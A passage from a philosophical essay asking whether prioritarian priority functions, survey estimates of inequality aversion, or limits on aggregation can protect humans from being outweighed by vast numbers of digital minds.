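Hong's rule protects humans by treating them as a separate group. A prioritarian who treats all individuals alike has to rely instead on a steep priority function, which also applies to choices that affect only humans. To reject the fall from 50 to 10, the prioritarian needs a γ of about 0.67 if there are a thousand digital minds per human and about 4.55 if there are a million. It is unclear whether anyone would accept such values if digital minds didn't exist.

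### A day at 10 and a day at 50

Nebel and Stefánsson suggest thinking of a unit of well-being as a year of very happy life. Suppose one child will die at 10, while many other people will die at 50. The others are five times better off, so an Atkinson function gives a day of life for the child 5^γ times as much weight as a day for any one of them. With γ = 0.67, one more day for the child counts as much as one more day for each of three others. With γ = 5, it counts as much as one more day for each of 3,125 others. (These figures, and the others in this section that involve γ, β or digital minds, are original calculations unless a source is named.)

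Many people would accept a ratio of three to one, so protecting each human against a thousand digital minds doesn't require unusual moral views. A ratio of 3,125 to one is much harder to accept, and γ = 5 looks even more extreme when the benefits are larger. It implies that one more year for the child would outweigh any number of extra happy years for 198 people who would otherwise die at 50.

But γ = 5 can also look moderate, because it gives a person who will die at 40 only about three times as much weight as one who will die at 50. Someone might accept it after thinking about people who are nearly equally well off, and only later discover what it implies about the child.

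### From small inequalities to large ones

Nebel and Stefánsson prove that modest judgements about small inequalities can commit a prioritarian to extreme judgements about large ones. They adapt the economist Matthew Rabin's theorem about aversion to financial risk.

Suppose Ann and Bob are equally well off, and we would refuse to take 0.5 points from Ann to give Bob 1 point, whatever level they start from. The following steps show what this implies at a level of 100.

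1. Since we refuse at 100, the point from 100 to 101 must be worth less than the half-point from 99.5 to 100.
2. Since we also refuse at 101, the point from 101 to 102 must be worth less than the half-point from 100.5 to 101.
3. Because g is concave, that half-point is worth at most half as much as the whole point from 100 to 101. So the point from 101 to 102 is worth less than half as much as the point below it.
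4. The same reasoning applies at every higher level, so the value of each further point more than halves. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never exceeds 2, all the points above 100 together are worth less than twice the first one.
5. They are therefore worth less than twice the half-point from 99.5 to 100. Concavity also makes the whole point from 99 to 100 worth at least twice that half-point. So if Ann loses one point, no gain to Bob can make up for it.

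By step 4, a point gained at a well-being level of 149 is worth less than one 560-trillionth as much as a point gained at 100. The argument extends to groups because prioritarianism adds up the value of each person's well-being. Nebel and Stefánsson note that someone who makes this judgement must also accept that an eight-point loss to one person in a hundred outweighs any gain to the other 99.

Perhaps few people feel sure about refusing to take half a point of well-being from one person to give another a whole point. Nebel and Stefánsson also think it seems reasonable to refuse to take 0.9 points from Ann to give Bob 1, because total well-being would rise by only 0.1. But if we refuse this at every level of well-being, we must also accept that an eight-point loss to half the population outweighs any gain to the other half.

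A prioritarian could reply that extremely well-off people don't need priority, so we should stop refusing such trades at high levels, but this helps less than one might expect. Suppose we refuse to trade 0.75 points for 1, but only at levels up to 100. We must still prefer everyone being at 75 to half the population being at 55 and half at 1.67 million. If we refuse to trade 0.99 points for 1 at levels up to 3,000, we must prefer everyone being at 500 to half being at 400 and half at about 6 trillion.

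The same method gives humans a minimum level of protection. Suppose we refuse to trade 0.9 points for 1 at every level from 10 to 100. Each point is then worth less than 90% of the point below it. Over the 90 levels between humans at 10 and digital minds at 100, this compounds into a very large difference in weight. In the original example, the break-even ratio exceeds 1.16 million, whatever the exact shape of g.

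A judgement about two equally well-off people, with no digital minds involved, can justify protecting each human against a million digital minds. But the result is very sensitive to that judgement. The guaranteed ratio falls to about 16,700 if we refuse only trades of 0.95 points or more for 1, and to about 810 if we refuse only trades of 0.99 or more.

### The same result in percentages

One might distrust these judgements because units of well-being are arbitrary. A tenth of a point sounds trivial, but it would be large if the units were large enough. Nebel and Stefánsson therefore prove a second version of the theorem for priority functions that depend only on ratios of well-being, as Atkinson functions do. This version needs the small judgement at only one level of well-being, because an Atkinson function then implies it at every other level.

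For example, suppose Ann and Bob are equally well off, and we would refuse to make Ann 0.5% worse off to make Bob 1% better off. The theorem then implies that a 2% loss to half the population outweighs any gain to the other half. If we refuse only when Ann would lose at least 0.95%, a 20% loss is enough to outweigh any gain.

These results are limits that hold without a calculation of γ. We can get exact figures by finding the γ that matches each judgement.

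| γ | Largest loss to Ann that a 1% gain to Bob can justify | Loss to half the population that outweighs any gain to the other half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990% | None |
| 2 | 0.980% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.971% | 29% |
| 5 | 0.952% | 16% |
| 11 | 0.901% | 7% |

Refusing to give Bob a 1% gain when Ann would lose 0.95% therefore implies a γ of about 5.3, which is enough to protect humans in the original example when there are a million digital minds per human. Refusing when Ann would lose only 0.9% implies a γ of about 11, which is enough for a trillion digital minds per human.

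Nebel and Stefánsson think refusing is just as reasonable if Ann would lose 0.95% as if she would lose 0.99%. This seems right, but it makes the judgement a poor guide to γ, because each extra unit of γ lowers the largest acceptable loss by only about 0.01 percentage points. Nobody's intuitions are precise enough to distinguish a loss of 0.98% from one of 0.95%, but the first corresponds to γ = 2 and a break-even ratio of 8,010, and the second to γ = 5 and a ratio of 2.5 million.

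The last column of the table is easier to judge, but our judgment may depend on how we describe it. Fleurbaey and Zambrano look at the share that the person keeps, which is about 84% with γ = 5. Protecting that much of what someone has may sound attractive. They find it hard to defend a γ of 1 or less, because it would let us take everything from one person for the sake of a billionaire. Nebel and Stefánsson describe the same kind of fact from the side of those who would gain. With γ = 5, we would have to refuse a wonderful future for half the population because the other half would be 16% worse off.

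Nebel and Stefánsson's objection is most persuasive when everyone starts out extremely well off, since people who lose 16% would still have excellent lives. Fleurbaey and Zambrano's function avoids this problem by protecting a smaller share of a person's well-being the better off that person is. It applies the Atkinson formula to ln(w/c), where c is a chosen minimum level. With c = 5 and γ = 2, a person at 10 keeps at least 71% of their well-being no matter how much one equally well-off person gains, while a person at 100 keeps at least 22%. In the original example, the break-even ratio is about 9,060, slightly higher than for an ordinary Atkinson function with γ = 2. But this function imposes an infinite penalty at c, so it has the same problems at c that ln w has at zero.

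### Which judgement should go?

One of the three responses Nebel and Stefánsson describe to their results is to keep both intuitions, about small and large inequalities, and conclude that prioritarianism is false. They hope this is right but are somewhat pessimistic about finding a better theory. Weighting people by rank has a similar problem. Suppose that in a population of 10,000 we refuse to trade 0.9 points for 1 between any two people in neighbouring positions. Then a two-point loss to half the population outweighs a gain of about 10²²⁹ points to each person in the other half.

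Alternatively, we could accept the extreme conclusions. This response would help humans most, but Nebel and Stefánsson consider it unstable. Prioritarians usually reject leximin as too extreme, but someone comfortable refusing unlimited gains to half the population has less reason to reject it. The remaining difference from leximin is that numbers still count, and that difference doesn't help humans.

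The remaining option is to give up our aversion to small inequalities. Nebel and Stefánsson suggest that we might have this aversion because we overgeneralise our attitudes to large real-world inequalities. If this aversion is mistaken, they would be inclined towards utilitarianism, although a prioritarian could also keep a low γ. With γ = 1, we would let Bob gain 1% as long as Ann lost less than about 0.99%, and a large enough gain to Bob could outweigh any loss to Ann short of losing everything. Humans would then have a break-even ratio of only 1,610.

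Nojoumian's argument for a ceiling, by contrast, starts from the small judgement. With an Atkinson function, we can refuse to trade a 0.9% loss for a 1% gain only if g has a ceiling. Prioritarians who are confident of that judgement have no reason to see the theorem as an objection. However, even refusing to trade a 0.99% loss for a 1% gain implies a ceiling, with a γ of about 1.01. Such a function does very little to protect humans, so an argument for a ceiling doesn't by itself justify a high γ.

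### Leaky buckets

We could ask how much priority non-philosophers give to the worse off, rather than relying on philosophers' intuitions. Many studies of income use a thought experiment by the economist Arthur Okun. We can take a dollar from someone with an income of $5,000 and give it to someone with $1,000, but we have to carry it in a leaky bucket. How much can leak out before the transfer stops being worthwhile?

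These incomes have the same ratio as well-being levels of 50 and 10. If we apply an Atkinson function to income, a coefficient of 1 justifies losing up to 80 cents of the dollar in the transfer, and a coefficient of 2 justifies losing up to 96 cents. With a coefficient of 5, the transfer would be worthwhile even if the poorer person received only a thirtieth of a cent.

Del Campo, Anthoff and Kornek (2021), in *Inequality aversion for climate policy*, collected 435 estimates of this coefficient from 24 studies. Some studies asked people whether they would accept a transfer in which some of the money is lost, and increased the loss until they refused. Others asked people to choose between an equal society and a richer but less equal one. A third group of studies inferred the coefficient from real tax systems or foreign aid.

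Most estimates based on whole societies or tax systems were between 1 and 2. When the donor was a particular person or country, the estimates were usually below 1. Del Campo and colleagues found very little support for values above 3. Fleurbaey and Zambrano cite two averages near 3: 2.9 in a survey of students and 3.27 in a representative sample from Ontario.

The lower estimates for identifiable donors probably reflect more than weak concern for the poor. Del Campo and colleagues suggest that people dislike imposing direct losses and may care more about their neighbours than about foreigners. Similar attitudes might make people reluctant to sacrifice humans for digital minds, but they wouldn't be evidence for a high γ, because a priority function doesn't depend on who loses or how close we feel to them.

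Fleurbaey and Zambrano think leaky-bucket questions produce estimates that are too low because they draw attention to the money society wastes, which makes people more reluctant to transfer money. They expect that asking how much of a person's income we should protect would produce higher estimates, because people would focus on that person's loss. This is a conjecture, and if it is right, the answers to both kinds of question partly depend on the wording.

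Del Campo and colleagues also reviewed studies that derive limits on the coefficient from general principles. One principle favours taking a percentage of what a rich person has in order to increase what a poorer person has by the same percentage. It requires a coefficient above 2. None of the principles sets a clear upper limit, so they don't rule out a coefficient of 5, but they don't support that value either.

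### Higher numbers from health surveys

Surveys about health often find much higher values. Most use a benefit trade-off exercise, in which people choose between improving total health and reducing the gap between a better-off and a worse-off group. In *Health Inequality Aversion in the United States*, Slejko, Ricci and colleagues gave US adults such an exercise online between June and December 2023. The *Equity-Adjusted Net Health Benefit Tool* presents research by Robson, Harlass and Brück (2026), in which 1,101 Dutch adults completed a similar exercise in June 2025. *Inequality Aversion in Health* covers a Norwegian survey that gave each person two different distributions of health. *Eliciting the level of health inequality aversion in England* (Robson, Asaria and Tsuchiya, 2016) reports an earlier English survey.

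| Country | People analysed | Median Atkinson coefficient | Median Kolm–Pollak coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | US adults | 12.12 | – |
| Netherlands | 472 | 5.36 | – |
| Norway | 946 | 3.52 | 0.05 |
| England | 246 | 10.95 | 0.15 |

At first, these results seem to give humans enough protection. If we could use the US median as γ, it would protect each human in the original example against more than a trillion digital minds. Willingness to give up some total health to help the worse off is also widespread, at 88% of participants in *Health Inequality Aversion in the United States* and 89% in the Dutch survey.

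But these surveys asked about small gaps. The US median implies that a health gain to the disadvantaged group counts six to seven times as much as the same gain to the advantaged group. With a coefficient of 12.12, this corresponds to groups whose health differs by only about 17%. In the Dutch survey, the weight is 2.6 and the gap is about 20%. These weights are fairly moderate and become enormous only when we apply the same coefficient to much larger gaps. For two people at 50 and 10, a coefficient of 12.12 gives the worse-off person about 300 million times as much weight, and nothing suggests that the participants would accept such a weight.

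The US survey also compared groups with different levels of social advantage. Respondents may have wanted to help the disadvantaged group because they consider social disadvantage unjust, not only because its members were less healthy. In that case, part of the measured aversion doesn't reflect priority for people at lower levels of well-being.

The answers may not reflect stable views either. In the Norwegian survey, the coefficients implied by a person's answers about one distribution of health didn't closely match those implied by their answers about the other. The Dutch researchers excluded more than half of the participants after checking for things like consistency and understanding of graphs. In Hurley, Mentzakis and Walli-Attaei's *Inequality aversion in income, health, and income-related health* (2020), nearly half the participants showed very low aversion to health inequality and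 nearly half showed very high aversion. When people are this divided, a few more answers on one side can move the median a long way, and the median may describe a view that hardly anyone holds.

### Why an income coefficient isn't γ

People can be averse to income inequality both because an extra dollar usually does less for a rich person's well-being than for a poor person's and because, like prioritarians, they give less weight to the well-being of someone better off. Income surveys measure the combined effect, while γ describes only the prioritarian weighting.

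To see how much this matters, suppose a person's well-being is y^a, where y is income and a is between 0 and 1. An Atkinson function of well-being then ranks incomes in the same way as an Atkinson function with the coefficient

η = 1 − a + aγ.

If well-being is proportional to income, a is 1 and the two coefficients are equal. If it is proportional to the square root of income, a is 0.5, so an income coefficient of 3 implies γ = 5. A utilitarian, who gives no priority to the worse off, could also have an income coefficient of 3 if each extra dollar's effect on well-being were inversely proportional to the cube of income. The same survey result is therefore compatible with a break-even ratio of 400 or of 2.5 million.

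We also can't assume that the falling value of money explains everything. Nebel and Stefánsson apply their theorem to a utilitarian who would refuse to take $500 from one person to give $1,000 to another whenever both have the same wealth, up to $100,000 each. If the falling value of money were the only reason, this utilitarian would also have to refuse to take $8,000 from one person with $75,000 to raise another's wealth from $75,000 to $17 trillion.

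Layard and Oparina asked about well-being itself, which is more useful. The median answer, a γ of about 0.5 for life satisfaction, would let about 780 minds per human outweigh the fall from 50 to 10. This median may be too low, because it includes people who struggled with the task, and those who understood it least showed almost no aversion to inequality, but it is still far below 5. Life satisfaction at one time also isn't the same as lifetime well-being, and the scale used to report it may not have a zero in the right place for an Atkinson function.

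Surveys can show whether a high γ describes a concern that people already have, but not whether that concern is right. Del Campo and colleagues admit that it is a "heroic assumption" to infer how society should treat inequality from how it does. For well-being, the evidence so far supports values of γ that would protect each human against hundreds or perhaps thousands of digital minds, but not against millions.

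### Choosing γ for its result

A prioritarian could set all this evidence aside and choose γ because it protects humans. In *Prioritarianism in Practice*, Adler and Norheim (2022) allow prioritarians to choose whatever degree of priority they judge reasonable, from almost none to almost absolute. Parfit likewise thought that we must use our judgement. Nebel and Stefánsson point out that if we can't trust our judgement about such trade-offs, we can't justify any particular degree of priority.

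But a γ chosen in this way would have to change with forecasts of the digital population. Suppose we expect a million minds per human and set γ at 4.55. A day of life for a child who will die at 10 then counts as much as a day for each of about 1,500 people who will die at 50. If the forecast rises to a billion minds per human, γ must rise to about 7.8, and the child's day counts as much as a day for each of about 280,000 such people. A hospital that treats only humans would have to change its priorities because the forecast of digital minds had changed.

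This conflicts with the usual reason for preferring prioritarianism to egalitarianism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Parfit's analogy of people at high altitudes, who find it harder to breathe but would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. In the same way, the importance of helping someone depends on how well off that person is, not on how others are doing. Separability makes this idea precise and implies that the number of digital minds elsewhere gives us no reason to change g.

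We could avoid revising γ by choosing a value high enough to protect humans from being outweighed by the largest physically possible digital population. But we would still have chosen the priority function for a reason unrelated to how much a person's well-being matters at each level. The function would also need to be so steep that it would give humans almost absolute priority over other humans who are slightly better off.

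Changing the scale of well-being is no better. If we replaced each level w with w⁴, a prioritarian with γ = 2 would rank outcomes exactly as someone with γ = 5 does on the original scale. This would make the priority look milder without changing any verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that we must choose a measure of well-being for its own plausibility, not to produce a particular moral ranking. A value of γ needs an independent justification for the same reason.

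A defender of high γ could reply that the original example is evidence about how much priority is right, just as Nagel's case of the two children is. This is reasonable, and we can test it without digital minds. Suppose one person would die at 10 instead of 50 so that a million people who would otherwise die at 100 could each live another five weeks. Someone who rejects this has a reason, independent of wanting to protect humans from machines, to accept a γ of at least 4.55.

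But if that person would still refuse the trade when a billion people gained five weeks each, γ would have to rise to 7.8, and if they would refuse it for a trillion, to 11, although the child's loss and each person's gain would be the same as before. No value of γ can express the view of someone who would refuse however many people gained, because they object to adding up the small gains at all.

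## Whether enough small gains should win

T. M. Scanlon's best-known case against adding up small gains is set in a television station. Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room, crushing a hand and giving Jones extremely painful shocks. Freeing Jones would require turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. Waiting until the match ends won't make the injury worse. In a passage Sakamoto quotes, Scanlon concludes that we shouldn't wait, whether one million, five million or a hundred million people are watching.

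Scanlon's contractualism explains why. On this theory, an act is wrong if any principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it, and people can reject a principle only on their own behalf. Jones can object to an hour of agony, while each viewer can object only to missing fifteen minutes of football, and that objection doesn't get stronger because millions of others miss it too. As van Gils points out, Scanlon does allow us to add up benefits and burdens within one person's life, but not across different people.

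Like Nagel's pairwise comparison, this reasoning counts against the policy that lowers humans from 50 to 10. With 1,000 digital minds per human, the minds together gain 100 points for every 40 a human loses, but no single mind gains more than 0.1 points. In *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, Steuwer grounds limits on aggregation in respect for each person who has a claim to help, including those we don't help.

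The transmitter case may be persuasive partly for reasons other than numbers. Jones is in an emergency, and missing part of a match may not lower anyone's lifetime well-being at all, whereas each digital mind does, by assumption, gain 0.1. The case is also about what we should do, while prioritarianism is about which outcomes are better. Someone could believe we should free Jones and still think that, with enough viewers, the outcome would be better if the match continued. A rule about how we may treat humans would then protect them, so the priority function wouldn't have to.

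Scanlon's reason also rules out too much if we apply it without exceptions. It would prevent a thousand people's losses of 39 points each from outweighing one person's loss of 40, because none of the thousand has as strong an objection as the person who would lose 40. Most opponents of aggregation therefore want to limit it rather than ban it.

### From one death to many headaches

Alastair Norcross argued in 1997 that such a limit is hard to maintain. In outline, the argument is:

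1. One early death is less bad than a slightly smaller harm, such as paralysis from the neck down, to each of some larger number of people.
2. That many cases of paralysis are less bad than a slightly smaller harm, such as losing the use of both legs, to each of some still larger number.
3. The same is true of each further link, through broken bones and sprained ankles, down to mild headaches.
4. "Worse than" is transitive: if A is worse than B, and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C.
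5. So some number of mild headaches is worse than one death.

The numbers don't have to be enormous. Suppose everyone starts at 50, and one person would fall to 10. At each link, we halve the loss and triple the number of people who suffer it. After nine links, 19,683 people lose about 0.08 points each. Anyone who accepts transitivity and thinks each link makes things worse must therefore accept that fewer than 20,000 barely noticeable losses are worse than one loss of 40. (The figures for this chain, and the others below for particular values of γ, are original calculations.)

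Prioritarians may need more people at some links. If γ = 1, at least four people must fall from 50 to 30 for the outcome to be worse than one person falling from 50 to 10. The minimum rises to seven if γ = 2 and 93 if γ = 5. But some number is always enough, so prioritarians have to accept the conclusion.

Their opponents reject different parts of the argument:

- Leximin rejects the first link, because no number of people at 30 can matter more than one person at 10.
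- Threshold rules reject the link that crosses the threshold. With a threshold of 40, enough falls to 30 are worse than one fall to 10, but no number of falls to 40 is worse than a single fall to 30.
- Larry Temkin rejects transitivity. When two harms are close in size, numbers matter a great deal, but when one harm is far larger, its size matters most. Temkin concludes that each link can be worse than the one before without the last being worse than the first.
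- Aggregate Relevant Claims can accept every link as a choice between two options and still save the life when the alternative is to prevent headaches, because it treats the headaches as irrelevant to a death.

Luptakova and Voorhoeve's (2023) rationale for thresholds, in *How Do People Balance Death against Lesser Burdens?*, is that harms that seriously obstruct a good life differ in kind from harms that don't. This is plausible for a death and a headache, but much less so for two neighbouring links in a chain of harms between them, especially since we can always add more links.

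### Are the links as obvious as they look?

An experiment casts some doubt on the links themselves. In *Similarity and the Trustworthiness of Distributive Judgments*, Voorhoeve, Stefánsson and Wallace (2018) asked 82 people, most of them students, which of two groups Britain's National Health Service should restore to perfect health. The researchers measured health on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health), and five of the groups formed a sequence.

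| Group | Health if untreated | Gain per person | People | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.05 | 48 | 2.40 |
| B | 0.91 | 0.09 | 27 | 2.43 |
| C | 0.87 | 0.13 | 19 | 2.47 |
| D | 0.83 | 0.17 | 15 | 2.55 |
| E | 0.78 | 0.22 | 12 | 2.64 |

Each group in the table is worse off than the one above it and would gain more in total. Utilitarianism, prioritarianism and leximin therefore all favour B over A, C over B and D over C. Yet most participants usually chose A over B, B over C and C over D. When the choice was between A and C, or between A and D, the majority chose the smaller, worse-off group, so the majority's preferences formed a cycle.

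About two-fifths of participants seemed to use a shortcut, deciding by the number of people when two options differed noticeably in that number but looked similar in the size of the harm. One participant chose A over B because it helped 21 more people and there was "only 0.04 difference in severity of problem".

Norcross's links are comparisons of this kind, so the shortcut may be part of why they seem obvious. Voorhoeve and colleagues raise the same doubt about cases in which Temkin and Stuart Rachels trade a pain's intensity against its duration, so the experiment also weakens the intuitive case against transitivity.

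However, the participants' choices don't show that Norcross's links are false, because every standard theory of justice rejects those choices. Utilitarians and prioritarians can support each link by making the increase in numbers large enough, without relying on how obvious the link feels.

### A few minutes saved on the road

Norcross also appeals to trade-offs that most people already accept. A lower speed limit would save some lives and add a few minutes to each driver's trip, but few people think we must keep lowering it as long as that saves lives.

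One could reply that drivers share the risk as well as the convenience. Suppose 1,001 people each have a well-being of 50, and a policy will lower one of them at random to 10 and raise the rest to 50.1. Each person's expected well-being rises by about 0.06, so everyone has a self-interested reason to accept the policy. The result is still one loss of 40 and 1,000 gains of 0.1.

This gives prioritarians less support for aggregation than one might expect. With γ = 2, the loss counts for 0.08 and the gains for 0.04, so the policy makes things worse even though everyone would choose it. Adler accepts this kind of result. Voorhoeve explains that Adler rejects the principle that a policy is better whenever it improves everyone's prospects, because we may know that the outcome will be worse whoever loses. Also, humans don't face a lottery in the original example, because they know they will lose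 40 points and get nothing in return.

### Numbers nobody can picture

John Broome and Michael Huemer, among others, think our intuitions about cases like Norcross's headaches are unreliable. Broome argues that we have no reason to trust intuitions about very large numbers, because even the best philosophers can't intuitively grasp tens of billions of people. Huemer adds that we underestimate the sum of many small quantities. Both were defending views in population ethics against Parfit's repugnant conclusion, but the same doubts apply to intuitions about trillions of digital minds.

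Some psychological evidence supports this. Paul Slovic and Daniel Västfjäll suggest that we may not feel much difference between saving 87 people and saving 88, although the 88th life matters as much as any other. Kindergarten children asked to place 3 on a line from 0 to 10 put it in the middle, as do adults without formal education in some Amazonian communities. They seem to feel differences between small numbers more strongly than differences between large ones.

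But this doesn't explain why someone would refuse to let *any* number of headaches outweigh a death. Our untrained sense of number seems to be roughly logarithmic, and logarithms have no upper limit. Someone whose moral judgements followed that pattern would demand far too many headaches, but some number would be enough. Education also changes the pattern, since fourth graders put 3 in about the right place on a number line.

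Someone who agrees with Scanlon can also reply that they don't need to picture the audience. They refuse to wait because no viewer loses much, which is equally true of a hundred viewers and a hundred million. This is a good reply to the charge of miscounting, but it leaves them relying on Scanlon's reason, which has the problem of the thousand losses of 39.

Adler argues that letting numbers win is a lesser evil than absolute priority. The doubts about large numbers strengthen this argument, because absolute priority gives implausible results even when there are only two people, as in the case of the headache pill, and that judgement can't be due to a failure to imagine billions. But Adler compares only these two views, so the argument has less force against someone willing to give up separability or to let the ranking depend on the available options.

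### What people choose

To test how the public makes these trade-offs, Luptakova and Voorhoeve asked people in the UK to advise a health system that could fund only one of two programmes. In the first choice, one programme would cure a fatal autoimmune disorder and the other would cure a nail disease that causes minor discomfort. In the second choice, paraplegia replaced the nail disease.

Participants first chose between programmes that would each cure 100 people. The researchers then asked those who chose to cure the fatal disorder how many people the other programme would have to cure for the two to be equally good. Participants could also answer that some number would be enough but they didn't know which, or that no number would be enough. The "didn't know" option should have reduced the number of people who answered "no number" only because they couldn't think of one. After excluding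 people who hadn't ranked the three conditions in the intended order of severity, the researchers had 389 responses.

Only 10–12% of participants let numbers win in both choices, as utilitarianism and prioritarianism do. Another 12% always put the fatal disorder first, as leximin does. The largest group, at 25–33%, thought that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh the deaths but that no number of nail diseases could. (The ranges depend on how one classifies participants who considered paraplegia nearly as bad as the fatal disorder.)

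Earlier surveys that Luptakova and Voorhoeve review show a similar pattern.

| Participants | Larger harm | Smaller harm | Share who always put the larger harm first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 students | 10 deaths from appendicitis | Cyst on the hand | 40.5% |
| 42 students | 10 deaths from appendicitis | Tumour causing severe headaches | 4.8% |
| 827 US adults | 10 cases of quadriplegia | Paralysis in one foot | 40% |
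| 827 US adults | 10 cases of quadriplegia | Paraplegia | 7% |
| 389 UK adults | 100 deaths | Nail disease | 71% |
| 389 UK adults | 100 deaths | Paraplegia | 13% |

The percentages aren't directly comparable. The students had to say how many cures would produce an equal benefit, which isn't the same as saying whom to save. In the US survey, the number of people with the smaller harm went no higher than a million.

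Another survey asked 642 British and Norwegian students whether a large enough raise for one poor person could outweigh a loss of £1 for every rich person, however many rich people there were. A third of the students said it could and also rejected leximin for incomes. But some may have thought that losing £1 does a rich person no harm, in which case there would be no harms to add up.

The researchers also calculated how large a population must be before the answers of students who rejected both swamping and absolute priority contradict standard conditions such as replication invariance. In a population ten million times today's, which is one suggestion for how many people may live in the future, all of those students' answers would contradict these conditions.

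These results are strong evidence against the claim that prioritarianism matches common sense, but weaker evidence that common sense is right. In the UK survey, 44% of participants gave answers that fit none of the standard theories, mostly because they gave equal priority to curing 100 people of paraplegia and saving 100 lives. Participants were also asked which programme to fund, so they may have been expressing a view about fair treatment rather than about which outcome is better.

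### A thousand to one

By replication invariance, the original policy, with a thousand minds per human, raises the same question as a much smaller case. We can therefore assess it without the kind of numbers that Broome distrusts. If we count well-being in years of happy life, the question is whether one person should die at 10 instead of 50 so that 1,000 people who would otherwise die at 100 can each live five weeks longer.

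A thousand people would fit in a large school, so if the trade still seems wrong, we can't dismiss that judgement by saying nobody can picture trillions. Prioritarians don't need to dismiss it, because they can reject the trade by setting γ anywhere above about 0.67.

However, Huemer's point about small quantities still applies. Five weeks may seem like nothing next to 40 years, but a thousand times five weeks is about a century. If one person could gain that century in exchange for 40 years, the trade would clearly be worth it. To test whether we are treating five weeks as nothing, we can imagine dividing the same century among ten people, so that each gains ten years. Many of us would probably find those gains a stronger reason to accept the loss.

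A prioritarian always prefers to spread a given total of extra years more widely among people who are equally well off, because each further year counts for less when it goes to the same person. With γ = 1, ten gains of 10 years count for 0.953 in total, and 1,000 gains of a tenth of a year count for slightly more, 0.9995. So if the 100 years seem more important when only ten people share them, steep priority can't be the explanation.

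Voorhoeve and colleagues describe a survey in which a substantial majority of senior Canadian health professionals made a similar judgement. They preferred giving 500 cancer patients 20 more years each to giving 10,000 patients one more year each. Both options add the same total number of years, and the second leaves less inequality. Voorhoeve and colleagues suspect the similarity shortcut here too, because one more year seems much like no extra time. If they are right, we should be careful with our reaction to the five weeks, even when only a thousand people get them.

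### A million to one

If there are a million digital minds for every human, they gain a total of 100,000 years for every 40 years a human loses. This again raises doubts about whether we can trust our intuitions about large numbers. If we sense numbers logarithmically, a million feels only twice as large as a thousand.

We can check whether our judgement responds to the ratio. Rejecting the trade at a thousand to one means judging that sparing 1,000 people the fall matters more than giving a million others five weeks each, while rejecting it at a million to one means judging that sparing one person matters more than those same gains. If both judgements seem equally obvious, either we haven't grasped the difference between one early death and a thousand, or we don't think the small gains should be added up at all.

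The US survey suggests that people refuse such trades for different reasons. It asked participants who had put the ten cases of quadriplegia ahead of up to a million smaller harms whether any number of people in the world would change their minds. Only 59% said that no number would. Some of the others may have wanted a very high ratio, which a steep priority function can provide.

Intuition is therefore least useful to a prioritarian in the cases where it is most needed. At a thousand to one, the judgement against the trade is fairly trustworthy, but a γ of 0.67 is already enough to reject the trade. At a million to one, rejecting it takes a γ above about 4.55, and we have more reason to suspect that we are misjudging the numbers. Someone who rejects the trade for Scanlon's reason can ignore both ratios, since no mind gains more than 0.1 in either case, but must still say which step of Norcross's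 argument is false.
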